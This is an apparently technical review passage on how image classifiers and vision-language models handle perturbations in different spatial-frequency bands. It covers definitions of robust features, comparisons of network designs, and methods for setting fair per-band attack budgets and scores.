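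Training images may also be a poor way to imitate the brain's use of frequency. Scrambling shifts the whole network's preference at once, whereas cells in the visual cortex have varied preferences even within a small area. Shao and colleagues accept that a network with the right mixture of preferences built into its architecture might become more robust. Their results, from one architecture and 50 categories, are evidence against steering frequency preference through training images, but weaker evidence against other methods.

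Shao and colleagues favour the explanation that a shift in frequency is a by-product of better representations. A network that separates categories cleanly has to emphasise features that stay stable when an object moves or the lighting changes, and many of those features may happen to lie at certain frequencies. In earlier work, they found that guidance made the categories more compact and easier to separate with a linear rule.

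To test this explanation, they showed 1,000 images to the steered networks and measured how differently each network represented every pair of images. They compared these differences with those in a person's brain activity for the same pairs. Most steered networks were no closer to the brain than the ordinary network. Strong low-frequency steering with mixed masks slightly improved the match in V1 and V4 (a middle region), but much less than neural guidance did. This fits the by-product explanation but does not prove it, because the experiment did not change the representations while holding frequency fixed. Training a guided network with a penalty that keeps its gradient spectrum unchanged would come closer to doing so. If the gain in robustness remained, the shift in frequency could not be its main cause.

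A spectrum also describes only part of what a network uses. The human channel contains about 7,400 of the 50,176 Fourier terms in each colour channel of a 224-pixel image, and two networks could use entirely different combinations of those 7,400. Adding up the power in each ring discards the direction of the stripes, so horizontal and vertical patterns count as the same. It also discards phase, so an image and its phase-scrambled copy have the same power spectrum even if the copy is unrecognisable. Training a network on noise with the spectrum of fog failed to protect it from fog. Similarly, a network that uses the same frequencies as the brain could use different features within them.

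## Whether one set of features can be robust in every band

Two networks can draw on the same frequencies and compute different features from them, so spectra alone cannot show whether one set of features could serve in every band. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a definition of a robust feature that does not depend on spectra. It covers tasks with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

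$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the perturbation set. The classifier computes a sum of its features with fixed weights and outputs the sign of that sum. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and the weights are those of the last layer, or readout.

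### A feature is robust only for a stated perturbation set

The word "robust" has no meaning here until someone specifies $\Delta$. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the case of a linear feature, $f(x)=a\cdot x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the dataset. Against $\ell_2$ changes up to size $\epsilon$, its robust usefulness is

$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{s}$$

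If the attacker may change only one band, the same calculation applies with $\|a\|$ replaced by the length of the part of $a$ in that band. A purely low-frequency haze therefore doesn't reduce the usefulness of a feature with no low-frequency part, however thick the haze is, as long as no pixel reaches black or white. The same feature may be fragile to high-frequency noise. If its usefulness is 0.4 and $\|a\|/s=0.5$, an attack of size 1 in the low band leaves its usefulness at 0.4, while an attack of the same size in the high band lowers it to −0.1, so the feature points to the wrong class.

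Goh plotted linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the high-frequency features were less useful and less robust against an $\ell_2$ attacker. The lower robustness follows from the spectrum of photographs. For a feature that measures a single wave, $s$ is the wave's typical strength. At the average slope of −1.2, a wave of 16 cycles is about 28 times weaker than a wave of one cycle, so the same $\ell_2$ change shifts the feature 28 times as far. If an attacker's budget in each band were proportional to that band's natural strength, the attacker would shift both features equally.

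The definition also counts a classifier's own answer as a feature. If the two classes are equally common and a classifier labels a share $p$ of images correctly under the worst permitted change, its answer has a robust usefulness of $2p-1$. In the two-band task with budgets of 5, an attacker can reverse either the low number or the high number, so neither is robust when the attacker may choose the band. The nonlinear rule's answer still has a robust usefulness of 1. Features robust in both bands therefore exist exactly when a robust classifier exists. To ask anything further, we have to specify which layer the features come from and what kind of readout may use them.

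Testing features one at a time can mislead too. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature $g$ with a non-robust, useless one $h$ gives a feature that is useful but not robust. A layer containing only $g+h$ and $g-h$ could then have no robust feature, yet a readout that adds the two recovers $2g$, which is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition permits such mixtures, and Goh calls finding a better definition an open problem.

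### Four theses about how much must be separate

For the roadside cameras, the practical question is how much of the classifier must differ between grainy and foggy pictures, and there are four possible answers.

| Thesis | What differs between grain and fog | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, fixed readout | Nothing | A single network trained with AutoAugment |
| Shared features, switching readout | How the final step uses the features | The nonlinear rule in the two-band task |
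| Separate features in one network | Some of the features themselves | The experts in TaFD |
| Separate networks with routing | The whole network, chosen by a router that inspects the picture | One camera network for grain and another for fog |

Each arrangement can behave like the ones above it in the table. For instance, a router that chooses between two identical networks behaves like one network. The success of separate networks is therefore no evidence that shared features would fail, and each thesis is best read as a claim about the least separation needed for robustness in every band.

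Conversely, a large enough single network could contain both camera networks and the router, and pass on their final answer as one feature. The theses differ only if we limit the network's size and fix the layer where we look for features. None of the four can avoid a forced conflict, because even a router and its networks give each image only one label.

### Robustness as a matter of distance

Ilyas and colleagues explain non-robust features as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. They study two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same spread. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so a direction in which images hardly vary can get a large weight. A small $\ell_2$ change in that direction then greatly changes the classifier's output.

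They prove that training against small $\ell_2$ attacks leaves the means alone and replaces a variance $v$ with

$$v_r=\frac v2+t+\sqrt{vt+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where $t$ depends on the size of the attack. In photographs, the directions are roughly the Fourier waves, and the high-frequency ones have the small variances. With $t=0.01$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.02 and a variance of 0.001 becomes 0.014. The weight on the strong, low-frequency wave falls by 2% and the weight on the weak, high-frequency wave by about 93%.

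In this linear model, $\ell_2$ training can reduce low-frequency robustness in absolute terms. It removes most of the high-frequency support from the classifier's sum but hardly changes the low-frequency weights, so a smaller low-frequency perturbation is enough to reverse the answer. Training with another distance would have produced a different tradeoff.

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) build features for any distance measure the user chooses. They draw a graph in which each image is a point, and join two images if the distance between them is below a threshold. The feature assigns each image a number so that joined images get similar numbers, while the spread of the numbers is fixed. It is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix.

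Suppose a dataset forms two clusters, with images at most $4\epsilon$ apart within a cluster and at least $10\epsilon$ apart across clusters. With a threshold of $6\epsilon$, the feature takes one value on each cluster, and moving every image by $\epsilon$ cannot change it. For data without such clearly separated clusters, Garg and colleagues prove a bound on how much the feature can change, which depends on how much the graph changes when the threshold shifts by $2\epsilon$. They also prove that, in some settings, if these features are not robust, no function that varies substantially over the dataset is robust.

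To apply this to frequency bands, one could define the distance between two images as

$$\max\left(\frac{\|x_L-x'_L\|}{b_L},\ \frac{\|x_H-x'_H\|}{b_H}\right)$$

Under this distance, a perturbation of size 1 may use the full budget in both bands at once. A feature robust under this distance would be a direct candidate for a shared set. No distance describes an attacker who can perturb only one band per image, because a low-band step followed by a high-band step reaches an image that neither kind of step can reach alone. Testing for robustness under this distance would therefore be stricter than one-band attacks require, and failing the test would not rule out a shared set for those attacks.

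Garg and colleagues compute their features without using the labels, so the features are not guaranteed to help with classification. In their experiments, a linear classifier on top of these features did well on attacked images, but the attacks were computed on other networks. Garg and colleagues note that stronger attacks might do more damage.

### Whether robust networks have features in common

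One argument for a shared set is that robust networks with different designs seem to learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network's features to rebuild each training image. They started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer gave nearly the same output as for the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was fairly accurate on both clean and attacked test images, even when its architecture differed from the first network's.

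Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared features across networks using targeted attacks, which are designed to make a network predict a chosen wrong class. If an attack computed on one network also makes a second network predict the intended class, the two networks probably use similar information in a similar way. They computed attacks on ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, using 1,000 ImageNet images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that other, ordinarily trained networks assigned to the intended class.

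| Network attacked | Source with ordinary training | Source robust to $\ell_2$ changes of 0.1 | Source robust to $\ell_2$ changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Training with an $\ell_2$ limit of only 0.1, less than a tenth of a brightness step per pixel value, greatly improved transfer, including to transformers. Springer and colleagues conclude that the features of slightly robust networks overlap with those of every network they tested.

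This is good evidence that the networks share features, but poor evidence that those features are robust. A successful transfer shows that both networks respond to some pattern that a perturbation of 16 steps can alter. The source networks were also trained against only one kind of perturbation, so the overlap is not evidence of robustness to fog. The attack smoothed its gradients with a Gaussian filter, which favours coarser patterns, and the networks may have less in common at fine detail.

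*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) compared networks' internal outputs directly and found that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and confirmed the trend on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four rose reliably with robustness.

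Klabunde and colleagues also found that the networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. They traced the disagreement to the readout, and retraining the readout on the robust features made the predictions more alike. Features and readouts can therefore fail separately, so a switching readout is worth testing before rejecting shared features. But both networks in each comparison had trained against the same $\ell_2$ limit, so comparing networks trained against different frequency bands would test the four theses more directly.

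### Human vision and varied training images

People recognise objects through fog and through film grain, so at least one visual system copes with both. However, noise within the human channel does disturb people, and researchers know little about human accuracy under optimised attacks in each band because they cannot compute gradients through a person's visual system. Human success also isn't evidence that people rely on the same features in every condition. A driver in fog may look for headlights and outlines and ignore paintwork, which would be closer to switching between sets of features.

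AutoAugment, which varies the training images, provides a more direct example because it improved accuracy on both noise and fog in one network with a fixed readout. But these accuracies are averages over changes that were not designed to fool the network, while robust features are defined by the worst case. Random changes move a linear feature much less than attacks of the same length do, so a feature can look stable under corruption and still have negative robust usefulness. The improvement also does not show that the same features helped with both corruptions, since the network may have learned some features that work in noise and others that work in fog.

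### Features from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* tests whether the model's internal features can help adversarial training. With only a linear readout added, the features of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network did, but they still needed robust training to withstand larger ones. Attacks on these features had little high-frequency energy, like attacks on adversarially trained networks.

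The method adds a loss term to adversarial training. As the classifier learns to label an attacked image, this term pulls its features towards those that the diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. The diffusion model stays fixed during training and is not used afterwards. All the classifiers in the table trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only. The ImageNet classifiers, both with and without the added term, also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

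| Classifier | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| With diffusion features | 89.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.4% | 54.3% | 43.5% |
| With diffusion features | 76.3% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| With diffusion features | 76.9% | 55.5% | 55.8% |

The gains were larger against the $\ell_2$ attack, which was not used in training, than against the $\ell_\infty$ attack. With a fixed readout, better features improved accuracy on clean images and under both attacks at once. This weakens the case that each kind of robustness needs its own features.

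Training on noisy images does not explain the result. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on similarly noisy images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, slightly below the accuracy without such guidance. The classifier also made the network more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

The diffusion features seem to spread class information over more directions. In the CIFAR-10 network without generated images, 14 principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) were enough to keep 99% of clean accuracy, compared with 42 with diffusion features. Using more directions might make a classifier more robust when a perturbation corrupts some of them, but this is a hypothesis.

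Both attacks in the table could use any frequency, so the results do not show whether robustness improved as much in the low band as in the high band. Adversarially trained networks do badly on foggy images, and the diffusion features have a similar bias towards low frequencies. Fog and band-limited attacks would be the most informative further tests.

### Conflicting gradients, experts and entangled features

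On the other side, joint training often seems to pull a network in two directions, because a weight change that lowers the loss on one attack raises it on another. Some of this is unavoidable in any joint training. At a minimum of the combined loss $L_{low}+L_{high}$, the gradients with respect to the weights add up to zero, so

$$\nabla L_{low}=-\nabla L_{high}$$

At the end of training, the gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. This conflict means that the final weights minimize neither loss on its own. Another set of weights, or a somewhat larger network, might still lower both.

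The gains from TaFD's experts have a similar weakness as evidence. A model with experts can imitate one without them, and TaFD also received information about the attack groups during training. Its advantage shows that separation helped under those conditions, but not that separation was necessary.

Another objection is that robust and non-robust features may not be separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns behind robust ones, such as the whiskers of a cat. To test this, they trained a classifier that had almost only non-robust features to learn from. They gave each training image a random new label and a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same method and reached 63.3% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10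 test images, although the training labels looked wrong to people.

Springer and colleagues then tested their classifier on images rebuilt from the features of a robust network, so that only robust features should indicate the label. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, accuracy should have been at chance. It was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10%) and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet (chance is 11%).

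Small perturbations can also shift robust features slightly, and the classifier might have learned from those shifts. To control for this, Springer and colleagues assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, which made robust features point to the wrong class. Accuracy was then 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on the nine-class task. The evidence for entanglement is therefore clear on the nine-class task but slight on CIFAR-10.

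Entanglement would make it hard to divide a network into a robust part and a fragile part, which counts against separate features as much as shared ones. Entanglement could even help a shared set. If whiskers and the outline of a head normally occur together, a readout can use one to check the other when noise or fog has damaged the picture. The experiment also defined robustness by an $\ell_2$ limit, and its non-robust features need not be high-frequency.

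### Features that depend on both frequency and position

All four theses become harder to test if features do not divide neatly by frequency. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, examined unaltered ImageNet images that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 labels correctly but an ordinary one mislabels. The validation set of 50,000 images contains 2,140 of these "jammed" images, and another 5,002 that only the ordinary network labels correctly.

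Removing frequencies above 50 cycles per image led the ordinary network to label 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, so their fine detail had apparently been misleading it. But the fine detail does not seem to be misleading in itself. When Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had labelled correctly, only 0.17% of the combinations received the jammed image's wrong label, compared with 99.9% when they put a jammed image back together from its own parts.

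They call this dependence spectral-spatial locking, meaning that the detail misleads only when it lines up with a particular coarse structure. The low transfer rate supports this, but they tested only images that both networks already got right, and the networks may be unusually hard to mislead on these. Combining the detail with borderline images would be a stricter test.

The recovery after filtering is weaker evidence that high frequencies caused the errors. By definition, the ordinary network is wrong about every jammed image, so a change that tips borderline cases can only raise its score. Painting over a 2% border also restored some correct answers. The filter did not improve accuracy overall, because it corrected the network's answers on about 680 jammed images but caused errors on about 4,900 of the 33,071 images that both networks had labelled correctly. Comparing the ordinary network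 with a second ordinary network, instead of the robust one, would show how many of these disagreements are related to robustness.

Cropping 2% from the edges of the images and resizing them removed 738 images from the jammed set and added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small changes redistribute the errors instead of removing them. Any two networks that keep their usual accuracy on slightly cropped images might show a similar pattern.

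The effect of an adversarial perturbation also depends on its position. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed targeted perturbations for individual images, then shifted them horizontally or vertically, wrapping them around at the edges. Such a shift doesn't change the power at any frequency. Perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels produced the intended class only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Universal perturbations, which are designed to work on many images, kept some of their effect when shifted.

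These results complicate the linear picture, in which low-frequency changes do not affect a feature that has no low-frequency part. If a network uses fine detail only in combination with the coarse structure around it, damaging that structure can disable the fine-detail feature too. Separate features for each band would then not be enough to isolate the damage. A router that uses only the power in each band would also fail to distinguish a harmful perturbation from a harmless shifted copy of it.

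### An experiment to separate the four theses

To find the least separation that works, researchers could fix a dataset, a total network size and an amount of training, and then train the four arrangements against the same attacks. They would begin with two specialists, one trained against low-band attacks and one against high-band attacks, and set the budgets so that each specialist scored, say, 60% in its own band. The comparison would then have four steps:

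1. Train one joint network, attacking each image in whichever band raises the loss more.
2. Freeze the joint network's features and train a new readout for each band, recomputing the attacks through the whole network.
3. Train a network with shared early layers and separate later layers for each band.
4. Train two smaller, entirely separate networks.

In the last three steps, the researchers would at first tell the classifier which band is under attack. The table shows hypothetical results that would support each thesis. Each figure is the accuracy in the band where the classifier is less accurate.

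| Joint network | New readouts | Separate later layers | Separate networks | What has to be separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% | Nothing |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 59% | The readout |
| 50% | 51% | 59% | 59% | Some features |
| 50% | 51% | 52% | 59% | The whole network |

The classifier would then have to detect the damage on its own, from the image or its features, and the attacker could try to deceive the detector too. If accuracy fell from 59% to 50% at this stage, the separate parts would be adequate, but an attacker could still manipulate the choice between them. Attacks should target each readout, branch or network in turn.

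If the joint network fails, its accuracy under attack on the training images would help explain why. If this accuracy were close to 100% in both bands, more training images might close the gap without any separation.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with several budgets, because the answer can change with the size of the attack, as it does in the two-band task.

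## How to compare robustness across bands fairly

Setting the budgets so that each specialist scores 60% in its own band works well for comparing network designs. It can't show whether networks are weaker in the low band or the high band, because it makes the two equally hard by design. An engineer who wants to know whether a camera classifier copes worse with smooth changes or fine-grained ones needs budgets that don't depend on the networks being tested. Several methods can set such budgets, and they can give opposite answers.

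### How large a change to allow in each band

The simplest rule is to give the perturbations in every band the same $\ell_2$ norm, as Yin and colleagues did for their heat maps. Perturbations can also be scaled so that people find them equally noticeable in every band, or so that each has the same fraction of the energy that photographs naturally have in its band.

Suppose the town's photographs have a typical length of 30 in the low band and 10 in the high band, so 90% of their energy is low-frequency. The shortest change that fools classifier C has a length of 6 in the low band and 3 in the high band. For classifier D, the length is 4 in both bands. Each rule sets a unit of change for each band, and a classifier's score is the number of units needed to fool it in its weaker band. For equal visibility, the unit is the shortest change that a viewer notices, and the figures for this unit are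 invented.

| Rule | Low-band unit | High-band unit | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal norm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Equal share of natural energy | 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Equal visibility, viewed close up | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Equal visibility, viewed from further away | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

D is better under equal norms, and C is better under equal shares. The rule also changes which band C is weaker in, from the high band under equal norms to the low band under equal shares.

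Matching perturbations by how visible they are to people can make either band look more robust, depending on the viewing distance. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* puts the peak of human contrast sensitivity at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree. If a 224-pixel image spans 3.5 degrees of the visual field, the peak is at 14 to 21 cycles per image. At half the distance, the image spans about 7 degrees and the peak moves to 28 to 42 cycles per image. Visibility also depends on how a change relates to the picture. In the same study, noise added to images was easier to see than the removal of content, even when the root-mean-square change was the same.

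Equal shares depend on how the evaluator divides the spectrum. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found that energy in ImageNet photographs falls with frequency raised to the power 2.46. A single wave at 28 cycles per image therefore has about 1/167 of the energy of one at 3.5 cycles. But an octave around 28 cycles contains about 64 times as many waves as an octave around 3.5, so it has 38% as much energy in total. The equal-share rule therefore allows a low-frequency change 13 times as long as the high-frequency one if the test uses single waves, but only 1.6 times as long if it uses octaves.

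### Distance towards another class

A budget could also depend on whether a change threatens to alter the correct label. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure how far a perturbation $\delta$ moves an image $x$ towards images of other classes:

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|}$$

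Here $\tilde x$ runs over 50 representative training images from each of the other classes. A value of 1 means the perturbation covers half the distance to one of them. The measure depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size (it is anisotropic), and on the image (it is local).

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the new measure on 150 corruptions (30 types at five severities) of 5,000 ImageNet images. By the $\ell_\infty$ norm, many corruptions that leave the object recognisable change an image as much as replacing it with one from another class. An $\ell_\infty$ limit that excludes the replacements therefore also excludes those corruptions. The new measure separates most corruptions from the replacements and rates weather corruptions as more threatening than noise of the same severity.

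The measure treats low and high frequencies differently, even though it does not divide the spectrum into bands. The difference between two photographs is mostly low-frequency, like the photographs themselves, so a smooth change can line up with it much better than pixel noise can. If these differences have the same 3 to 1 proportions as the town's photographs, a well-aimed high-band change can be three times as long as a low-band one before it reaches the same value of the measure. The equal-share rule instead allows the longer change in the low band.

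Changing the budget also reversed the ranking of two real networks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, ViT-S-ConvStem scored 5% and XCiT-L12 scored 4%. When Muthukumar and colleagues also limited the new measure, the scores rose to 13% and 17%. They computed ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks and then moved them inside the new limit, so the attacks were not optimised for the combined set, and a better attack might change the ranking again.

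### Random noise or an optimised attack

Which band is weaker can depend on whether the test uses random noise or an optimised attack, even when the perturbation has the same norm in both bands. For example, a classifier might compute a weighted sum of a 32 by 32 image, where the weight vector has length 1 over the 81 lowest-frequency terms and length 2 over the other 943. An attack of length 1 shifts the sum by 1 in the low band and by 2 in the high band. Random noise of the same length typically has an effect smaller by the square root of the number of terms, so it shifts the sum by about $1/\sqrt{81}\approx0.11$ in the low band and $2/\sqrt{943}\approx0.07$ in the high band. The high band is therefore twice as sensitive as the low band to the attack, but the low band is 1.7 times as sensitive as the high band to the noise.

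The added noise in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* is random, with only its frequency band chosen, although the paper calls it adversarial. The researchers first measured the contrast sensitivity of eight vision-language models by showing each one patches of band-limited noise at 160 levels of contrast and asking whether the image contained a pattern. A model's threshold was the contrast at which it answered yes half the time, and its sensitivity was one divided by that threshold. Plotting sensitivity against frequency gives a curve that can be compared with the human one. The models' correlations with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, but none matched both its shape and height.

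The researchers then tested whether these curves predict errors in classifying photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. They either added noise to one frequency band at a time or weakened the image's own content in that band, keeping the root-mean-square change equal across bands. For two models of the InternVL3 family, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model was most sensitive to patterns. This usefully links a quick test to errors on real images, but the results cover only two of the eight models and do not show whether the curves predict the success of optimised attacks.

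When a test removes content, changes of equal length can also remove different fractions of each band. In the town's photographs, deleting the whole high band changes the image by a length of 10, while a low-band change of that length removes only a third of the band's amplitude. A model could pass the low-band test because most of the low-band content is still present.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* used both random noise and optimised attacks. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on 400 multiple-choice questions about images. They ran PGD attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies, to high frequencies, or not at all.

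| Attack | Success rate | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High frequencies only | 82.3% | 94.8% |
| Unrestricted | 81.3% | 95.3% |

The 79% success rate shows that low-frequency attacks work on this model, but not that the model is especially weak at low frequencies. With 400 questions, each success rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between the attacks could be chance. The attacks may also have been too strong to reveal a difference, since all three changed nearly every answer. A smaller limit on perturbation size, or a search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, would make the comparison more informative.

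Random noise changed about half of the answers in every band, which is surprisingly high given that rotating the images changed only 12% of answers in the study's main experiment. The noise formula uses the same multiplier in every band and doesn't equalise the noise's energy after filtering. If the low band had fewer terms, its noise was weaker, so equal error rates would mean the model was more sensitive there.

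The researchers reasonably conclude that the model depends on both low and high frequencies, since removing either changed its answers. They also tracked the difference in log-probability between the model's chosen answer and the runner-up. As they removed more of the spectrum, this margin often shrank well before the answer changed. Reporting the margin for each band would therefore reveal losses that don't show up in accuracy.

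### One score or several

Combining the bands into one score can hide a severe loss in one band. For example, a defence could improve accuracy in two bands but badly reduce it in the third.

| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Mean | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 75% | 45% | 70% | 45% |
| Defended | 50% | 85% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The defended network's mean accuracy is five points higher than the undefended network's, even though its accuracy in the low band is 40 points lower. Its accuracy in its worst band is also higher, because a different band is now the worst. Only a band-by-band comparison of the two networks shows the 40-point loss.

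When a score is relative to a baseline, as mean corruption error is, the choice of baseline can change which network appears more robust. If the undefended network is the baseline, the defended network's error ratios in the three bands are 5.0, 0.6 and 0.18. These average 1.93, so the defence appears to almost double the error. If the baseline has an 80% error rate in every band, the undefended network scores 0.375 and the defended one 0.31, so the defence appears to help. A band where the baseline makes few errors has a large influence on the score.

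Separate accuracies for each band also don't show whether the errors fall on the same images. If a network scores 80% in each of three bands, the share of images it labels correctly in all three could be from 40% to 80%. That share is the relevant score when an attacker can choose the band for each image.

### Correcting for clean accuracy

Accuracy on clean images can determine which of two defences appears better, as an experiment by Kihara and colleagues shows. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary ImageNet photographs while also teaching it to imitate a network trained on recordings from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. They compared this event-distilled network with others of the same design, using noise at 95% of the highest frequency the images can hold. In the table, accuracy under noise is clean accuracy minus the reported drop.

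| Training | Clean | Under high-frequency noise | Drop in points | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 44.3% | 29.6 | 60% |
| Event-distilled | 69.7% | 57.5% | 12.2 | 82% |
| Noise-trained | 74.4% | 58.2% | 16.2 | 78% |
| Adversarially trained | 66.0% | 64.5% | 1.5 | 98% |

The event-distilled network loses fewer points of accuracy on noisy images than the noise-trained one, but the noise-trained network still labels slightly more of them correctly. A town choosing a camera classifier should compare the number of correct labels. A researcher asking whether training made a network less sensitive to noise should look at the drop or the share of accuracy kept. Neither measure is enough alone, because a network that always gives the same answer has no drop.

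Another option is to test only on images that both networks label correctly when clean. Both networks then start at 100% accuracy, but the test leaves out the harder images and may make both look more robust than they are.

Averaging over severities can also hide a reversal. Under mild pixelation, the event-distilled network kept more of its clean accuracy than the ordinary one, but under severe pixelation it kept less. Kihara and colleagues think the event-distilled network relies on continuous edges, which coarse pixels break up.

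### Where to divide the spectrum

CIFAR-10 images hold only four octaves of spatial frequency, from 1 to 16 cycles per image, while 224-pixel images hold nearly seven. Tests on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot show whether a method affects 30 cycles per image differently from 100. Enlarging the images does not help, because it adds no natural content above 16 cycles per image. Sharma and colleagues suspected that image size explained why they did not find the low-frequency effect on CIFAR-10, but later experiments with shrunken images gave evidence against this.

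Vision-language models often resize an image before analysing it, which can remove the highest frequencies or change the number of pixels per cycle. *Same Answer, Different Representations* notes that a 16-pixel shift is a different fraction of the input for different model families, and the same problem affects any perturbation whose scale is given in pixels. Evaluators should therefore state both the file's resolution and the resolution at which the network receives the image.

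Dividing the spectrum into only low and high can hide a weakness in the middle. Suppose one network's error rates in four bands, from lowest to highest, are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and another's are 25% in all four. If we average the two lower bands and the two higher bands separately, both networks have a 25% error rate in each half. This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues' training on coarse images and noisy patches left a weakness at middle-to-high frequencies.

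Averaging error over individual waves gives the coarsest ones almost no weight. On a 224-pixel image, about 9,900 Fourier terms have frequencies up to 56 cycles per image, and only 37 of them have 3.5 cycles or fewer. If a network failed at all 37, its average error over the 9,900 terms would rise by less than half a percentage point. Octave bands, each of which spans a doubling of frequency, give the coarse frequencies more weight.

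The same words can also refer to different frequencies in different studies. Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, divide the spectrum into seven or nine rings and say that much of what earlier work called high-frequency falls in their middle range. Their measurements begin with a vision-language model's attention map, which shows how strongly the question directs the model to each patch of the image. They take the map's Fourier transform and compute the share of its energy in each ring, $W(\omega)$. They then multiply this by the energy of the corruption in the same ring, $\Delta F(\omega)$, and add up the products:

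$$S=\sum_{\omega}W(\omega)\,\Delta F(\omega)$$

A corruption should change the model's confidence in the correct answer more when this overlap is larger. In four runs with two Qwen3-VL models and two sets of questions, the correlation between the overlap and the change in confidence was between 0.26 and 0.42. Part of this correlation could come from the corruption's strength, because a stronger corruption has a larger $S$ whatever its spectrum. Comparing different questions about the same image with the same corruption holds strength fixed. The correlation was then between 0.15 and 0.38, so the overlap explained at most about 15% of the variation.

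The frequencies in the attention spectrum and the corruption spectrum may not match. One of the attention maps has only 12 by 16 patches, so it can hold at most 6 cycles from top to bottom and 8 from left to right. The image can hold much finer waves. If the rings divide each spectrum into equal steps up to its own limit, as the description suggests, the outermost ring covers far higher frequencies in the corruption than in the attention map. The correlation would then be evidence of a link between relatively fine attention and relatively fine damage, but not of a link at the same frequencies.

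### What the test sets cover

Bucarelli and colleagues also sorted their 78 corruption settings by spectrum. About 76% of the observations were low-frequency, 16% middle, 4% high and 4% spread across the spectrum. High-frequency corruptions had the smallest effect in three of the four runs, and they argue that such corruptions are less of a problem for these models than earlier work assumed. But only about three of the 78 settings were high-frequency, and the corruptions did not have equal energy, so the high-frequency ones may have done little harm because they had less energy.

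These proportions seem to contradict the earlier finding that CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C give smooth changes too little weight. However, the corruptions differ, and so does the definition of "low-frequency". Bucarelli and colleagues classify a corruption by the frequencies where its energy lies, whereas Yin and colleagues classify it relative to natural images. An evaluator can check which frequencies a benchmark covers by plotting each corruption's spectrum both raw and divided by the spectrum of the test photographs.

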